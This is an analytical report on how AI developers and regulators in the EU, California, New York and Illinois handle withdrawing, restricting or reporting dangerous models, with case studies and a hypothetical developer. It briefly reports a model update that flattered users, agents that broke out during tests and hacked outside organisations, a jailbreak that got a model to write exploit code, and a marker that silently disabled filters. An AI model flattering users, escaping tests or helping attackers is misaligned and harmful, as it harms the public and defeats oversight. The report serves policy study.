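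The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also disables or takes out of service the systems customers already have. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can do both at once by shutting off access.

From August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers suitable commitments, such as tightening a filter, the Commission can make them legally binding.

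The weak part is the trigger condition. The article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" for measures that reduce a risk, but for withdrawal it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". It names no capability threshold and no deadline. The Commission can therefore act on dangers nobody foresaw, but a company also has room to argue in court for a long time. A request covers only the EU market, so a dangerous model could remain available everywhere else.

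### How quickly companies have acted

Companies can act quickly once they decide to, though the clearest example involved no capability threshold. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, that made it excessively flattering and inclined to endorse users' doubts and angry impulses. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but formal tests and user trials looked good. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was easier because OpenAI had a tested older version to return to and hardly anyone had come to depend on the new one, which was only days old.

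The filter gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 lasted much longer. The company first released a model behind its biological-weapons filters in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a marker meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so nothing reached the reviewers who might have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them could not have screened out even the lower tier of attackers that Anthropic plans for. Version 2.2 allowed weaker filters for trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent assurance, so this route probably fell short of ASL-3 from the day the standard took effect.

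Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were short, while real help with a weapon would take repeated use over weeks. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, so many contractors had as much repeated access as an attacker would need. The search is better evidence, although it depends on one model recognising harmful requests, which may be disguised.

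Anthropic revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and warned that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. It withdrew no models, and did not need to once the filters were running. But the public did not learn of the gap until 14 August, about four months after it closed. The current policy allows such a delay, but the new state and European laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

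On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The key worked for several weeks. After an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026, it contained the problem within 90 minutes.

| Case | How long the problem lasted before the company acted | How long the response took |
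|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About two days after the full release | New instructions the same night, old version restored about two days later |
| Contractors' stolen key | Several weeks | 90 minutes |
| Contractors' missing filters | Eleven months | Closed in April 2026, made public in August |

Most of the delay comes before anyone notices the problem. A clause requiring withdrawal within 72 hours would have made no difference in the case of the missing filters, because the 72 hours would not have started until somebody looked. Regular checks that each safeguard is running on every route to the model would have helped more.

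Logging is an important part of such checks, but customers dislike it. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its Fable models, partly to study jailbreaks. According to ai.rud.is, the company has caught some attacks only by comparing many requests over time, since each one looked harmless by itself. Customers who had paid not to have their data stored must give that up.

### Fable and Mythos, two versions of one model

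On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have identical weights. Fable was for everyone and had the strictest filters Anthropic had used, while Mythos had fewer filters and went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic has therefore already built two of the steps, a filtered version and one limited to vetted partners. However, the public version's safety depends on its filters, because the dangerous ability is still in the model.

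Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

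Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone to restrict access for some. In response, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check nationality.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again. By 30 June it had lifted the controls, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding work more often. Blocked requests to Fable now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is much like the interim measure in version 2.2 of switching to a weaker model for one subject.

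Anthropic complied but disputed the order. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that applying such a standard across the industry would halt new releases. Its tests support the first two points, and the government's own AI testing centre later agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. However, the comparison with other models shows only that this jailbreak gave attackers little. A later one could give them more, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

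Viewed as an if-then commitment, the order consisted almost entirely of a fallback. It had no published threshold, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the order did not specify which safeguards would end the suspension. Anthropic had wanted a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Article 93 is closer to such a process, though its trigger is vague.

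This was also not a case of a model crossing a company threshold, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer withdrawing a released model because it found that the model had crossed a capability threshold. Developers have instead held models back before release or limited who gets them. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at launch, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

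The absence of withdrawals could mean that precaution before release works, as it did when Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without waiting for proof that the model needed it. It could also mean that companies rarely retest old models as thoroughly as new ones, or that they move thresholds when a model gets close to them. The public record does not show which explanation matters most.

### Weights that anyone can download

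None of the six steps works on a model whose weights the developer has published. Each step relies on requests passing through the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, refuse a user or switch the model off. Anyone who downloads the weights, like anyone who steals them, can run the model unfiltered and train away its refusals. The developer can take down its own download page or change the licence, but it cannot delete other people's copies, and someone planning an attack will ignore the licence.

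In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had shared them publicly. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. A leak makes a model as hard to withdraw as a deliberate release does.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy noted that red-teaming may be impossible to pass if a company releases the weights, since anyone can remove the safeguards. The fallback for an open model therefore has to take effect before release, and the tests have to allow for everything people will do with the model later. Suppose better techniques raise a model's effective compute 1.5-fold every six months. A developer that hosts its model and retests it twice a year needs a safety margin of about 1.5-fold, and can restrict the model if it gets too close to the threshold. An open model that people will use for three years needs a margin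 of about 11-fold, because it has to cover six such rises.

OpenAI followed part of this approach before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold. The test doesn't show how dangerous the model could become with techniques developed after 2025. A developer could learn more by offering a model on its own servers for several months before releasing the weights.

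Open models also make withdrawing a hosted model less effective. ai.rud.is complains that Mythos 5 remains available by invitation only while models it describes as equally capable, such as GLM 5.3, are freely available. If that is right, restricting Mythos 5 mostly inconveniences defenders, though it would still limit access to any ability the free models lack.

### Customers who depend on the model

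Companies build products on a model and tune their instructions to its behavior, so a sudden replacement can break their software. Developers therefore usually announce retirements in advance. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If a company gave the same notice before withdrawing a dangerous model, the model would stay on sale 20 times as long as under the imaginary Alder's 72-hour rule.

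Private users can be attached to a model too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI had not removed it for safety reasons, but a company that has reversed an ordinary replacement under pressure will find a safety withdrawal harder to maintain, especially if it can't publish the evidence of danger.

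Withdrawal becomes more disruptive the longer a model is on sale. Anthropic cited its "hundreds of millions" of users as a reason not to recall Fable over a narrow flaw. But wide use is also a reason to withdraw a flawed model, because more attackers can reach the flaw. Abrupt withdrawal can itself do harm. Some of the partners who lost access to Mythos for two weeks or longer were using it to find and fix flaws in important software.

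Developers can reduce these costs before they have to restrict a model. They can keep an older model running as a substitute, and customers can design products that work with either one. O'Brien and colleagues recommended agreeing with customers beforehand that the company may restrict or shut down a model. A contract could say, "We may restrict, replace or suspend a model without notice if we treat it as having met a safety threshold or find that a required safeguard has failed." Customers will accept this term more readily if every large developer includes it. Otherwise, customers who can't accept any interruption will move to a supplier that promises none, the coordination problem that O'Brien and colleagues described.

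## Conditional duties in law: the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

A law can solve the coordination problem that O'Brien and colleagues described because it binds every large developer at once. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it a legal duty. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have such rules. Developers have to write down their own thresholds, and the rules hold them to what they wrote, to varying degrees. The European, Californian and New York rules do not set a level of ability at which a model is too dangerous, and the Illinois law, which resembles the other two state laws, does not seem to either.

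| Part | What the rules require | What they leave to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | Written thresholds for catastrophic risks | What to measure and how high to set the level |
| Determination procedure | EU: a full assessment before release, usually with outside evaluators. Illinois: yearly audits from 2028 | The ruling on whether a model has crossed the threshold |
| Required response | EU: "appropriate" safeguards and a list of security measures. States: whatever the developer's framework promises | The strength of filters and other protections against misuse |
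| Fallback | EU: no development, sale or use of the model unless the risk is acceptable. States: whatever the framework promises | What counts as acceptable and, in the states, whether to promise a halt at all |
| Reporting duty | Deadlines for reporting incidents and changes to the framework | Whether to announce promptly that a model has crossed a threshold |

### The European code of practice

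The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can choose to comply by following the code of practice that the Commission released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Those that don't sign the code must meet the same duties by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's section on systemic risk.

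The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but under the code it must show one to the Commission's AI Office if it sells a model with systemic risk.

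A signatory sets its trigger conditions by defining "systemic risk tiers" for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each tier must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. This closes a gap in the Seoul text, which allowed a company to count its own safeguards when deciding whether a model had reached a threshold. There must always be a tier that the model has not reached, and the company must outline the safeguards that each tier calls for. Anthropic had not outlined the safeguards for ASL-4 when it released Claude Opus 4.

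The company also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, which gives the authorities some warning. The code treats automated AI research as a possible source of risk rather than as one of the four dangers, so a threshold like the one Anthropic met in November 2026 would probably fall under loss of control.

In its acceptance criteria, the company explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. It must include a safety margin for gains in ability after the test, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. The code doesn't specify the size of this margin. Suppose a company's tier starts at 20 solved tasks. If later tools might add three tasks and weak elicitation might hide two more, the company should act at 15. A company that assumes one task for each would act at 18, and the AI Office could not point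 to a figure in the code to reject that choice.

The determination procedure is more demanding than most companies' own. A signatory runs light tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at least before release. Its testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, often more than companies have before a release. Independent evaluators must also take part, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. The company still decides, but it has the burden of proof because it may proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable.

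The required response is specific about security but vague about misuse. Protections against misuse must be "appropriate" and hold up under attack. The code gives examples, such as filters and restricting access to vetted users, but sets no minimum. For security, a company must plan for insiders and for outside attackers, described as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The code's examples of insiders include senior managers, senior researchers and the AI models themselves. Two months before the code came out, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, which would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

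The listed security measures include a register of every copy of the weights, strong encryption and background checks on staff with access. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The whole security commitment lapses if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This works somewhat like a competitor exception but is easier to justify, because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than a free one.

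### The rule on proceeding

Among the four regimes, only Measure 4.2 of the code sets a fallback that applies whether or not the developer has promised one. A signatory "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. It must also withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary".

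The rule covers training and internal use as well as sale, and it makes no exception based on what competitors do. Anthropic has signed the code, but its own policy does not require a delay when a rival is careless.

The weakness is that the company defines "acceptable". It could write criteria that measure its risk against its rivals', which would restore the competitor exception. The AI Office could object, since the company must justify its criteria and keep its framework "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. But best practice means what providers of such models accept, so the legal standard would fall if they all lowered their standards.

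### What the AI Office receives

The reporting duty is the most precise part of the code.

| What the signatory reports | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A new or changed framework, unredacted | 5 business days after the company approves it |
| A Model Report on a new model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| An update on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
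| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines for reporting an incident start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

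In a Model Report, the company must justify its decision to proceed and state which conditions would undermine that justification. It attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores. It also describes how it expects to develop its models over the next six months, including any use of AI in that work. Only national security law can justify redactions. The AI Office can therefore see the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment, though only at a high level. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

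### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information and access to models, order safeguards, impose fines, and request a model's withdrawal under Article 93. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect these powers. The Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough.

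The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

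The agents broke out during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to testing. If they are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which the most alarming incidents of 2026 began. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary, and the fines are for breaches of the Act. OpenAI's misalignment clause had a similar gap.

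The AI Office also has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. An outside panel of 60 scientists can help, and it held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves (European Commission). By early December, the Commission did not seem to have fined any developer under these rules.

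### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

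Such a developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it applies when a model passes a threshold (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). When it releases a new model, the developer also publishes a summary of its risk assessment. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of the risks from using its models internally.

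California therefore requires a developer to address most of the five parts but lets it decide what to write about them. The law does not set a threshold, prescribe a filter or order a halt. The developer must, however, follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. The unresolved complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relies on this duty.

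The same duty gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that has firmly promised to pause breaks the law if it carries on, while one that has promised only "appropriate action" can hardly break it. Companies can also separate the promises they make to satisfy the law from their voluntary ones. Anthropic, for example, has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that the compliance framework copies California's wording on updates almost exactly. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic withdrew the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

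A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. Zhu points out that the law does not define the term, so the developer is the first to judge whether the deadline applies. Zhu proposed a list of every change, which neither California nor the EU requires.

Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow, mostly covering events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

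New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Developers must publish a framework, put it into practice and "describe in detail" how they test for catastrophic risk. The main difference is the shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

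The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a fallback, which would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that rule in amendments agreed with the governor. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar rule, SB 1047, in 2024.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum penalty of 3% would be $1.5 billion, while the Californian maximum for one violation would equal about ten minutes of revenue. In California and New York, the damage to a company's reputation from a public case will probably matter more than the fine.

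The federal government could still override the state laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that this would generally take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order.

### Illinois's auditors

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

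The other two states, California and New York, rely mostly on what developers write about themselves. An auditor with access to a company's records could check those accounts, including whether tests ran on schedule and whether the filters covered every route to a model. A yearly audit might have caught the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors sooner, if the auditor had checked that route.

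The auditor's usefulness also depends on how specific the framework is. An auditor needs only two timestamps to check the imaginary Alder's promise to withdraw a model within 72 hours, but has no such definite test for a promise of "appropriate safeguards."

### One crossed threshold under four regimes

Suppose Alder is large enough for all three state laws to apply, has signed the European code, and has published its complete five-part commitment as its framework. On Monday 1 March 2027, its panel rules that an unreleased model has met the trigger condition by solving 24 of the 40 hacking tasks. The safeguards will take another three months to complete.

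| Regime | Must Alder hold the model back? | Whom must it tell about the ruling, and by when? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, until it determines that the risk is acceptable | The AI Office, in the Model Report at release. If the ruling leads Alder to change its framework, the new text is due 5 business days after approval |
| California | Yes, because its framework promises this | The regulator by 4 March and the public by 31 March, because its framework promises this. If staff use the model, its risks also belong in the next regular summary to the Office of Emergency Services |
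| New York | Yes, for the same reason | The same, under its framework |
| Illinois | Probably, for the same reason | Its auditor can examine the decision from 2028 |

The European Union, California and New York set no deadline for reporting the crossing itself, and Illinois does not seem to set one either. The dates of 4 and 31 March come from Alder's own promises. The European code comes closest to requiring a prompt notice. If 20 tasks was Alder's highest tier, the company now needs a higher one that the model has not reached, and the AI Office will see that tier in the revised framework. But the code requires the revision only "without undue delay" after Alder reviews the framework, so the notice could take weeks.

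The difference between Europe and the states is clearer for a company with a weaker framework. Suppose a rival, Birch, has the same model but promises only to "take appropriate measures". In California and New York, Birch could release it on 2 March without safeguards and argue that it had kept its promise, as long as it published an honest summary of the risks. In Europe, Birch would first have to conclude that the risk was acceptable and justify this in its Model Report. The AI Office could reject the justification, but perhaps only after the release, because it might not receive the report until the day Birch starts selling the model.

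Alder's board could also use the waiver in its own framework by voting unanimously to release the model for 30 days. Neither state would have a rule against this, but the code has no waiver, so Alder would still need to find the risk acceptable.

If Alder instead raised its threshold from 20 tasks to 30 on 1 March, the AI Office would receive the new text by 8 March. California would allow Alder until 31 March to publish it. During that month, Alder could claim that the new threshold already applied, although a court might hold Alder to the published threshold of 20.

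The deadlines become much firmer after an incident. Suppose Alder releases the model too early, and a customer bypasses the filters and directs it to attack a power company. Working without supervision, the model causes a blackout that costs more than $1 billion. Alder learns of the model's role on 8 March.

| Deadline | Who must hear from Alder | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | An authority such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger | California, 24 hours |
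| 10 March | The European AI Office | EU code, 2 days |
| 11 March | New York state | RAISE Act, 72 hours |
| 23 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, 15 days |

If the attack had only stolen a company's files, Alder would still have had to tell the AI Office within five days, but the theft would probably not have counted as an incident under California law.

The authorities would therefore hear of the blackout within days, although Alder had known about the danger since 1 March. A legislature could require earlier notice by adding, "A developer must tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding that a model has met a threshold, or that it cannot rule this out, and must state which required safeguards are not ready." The last clause would matter most, because a regulator who knows that safeguards are missing can ask about them before the model goes on sale.
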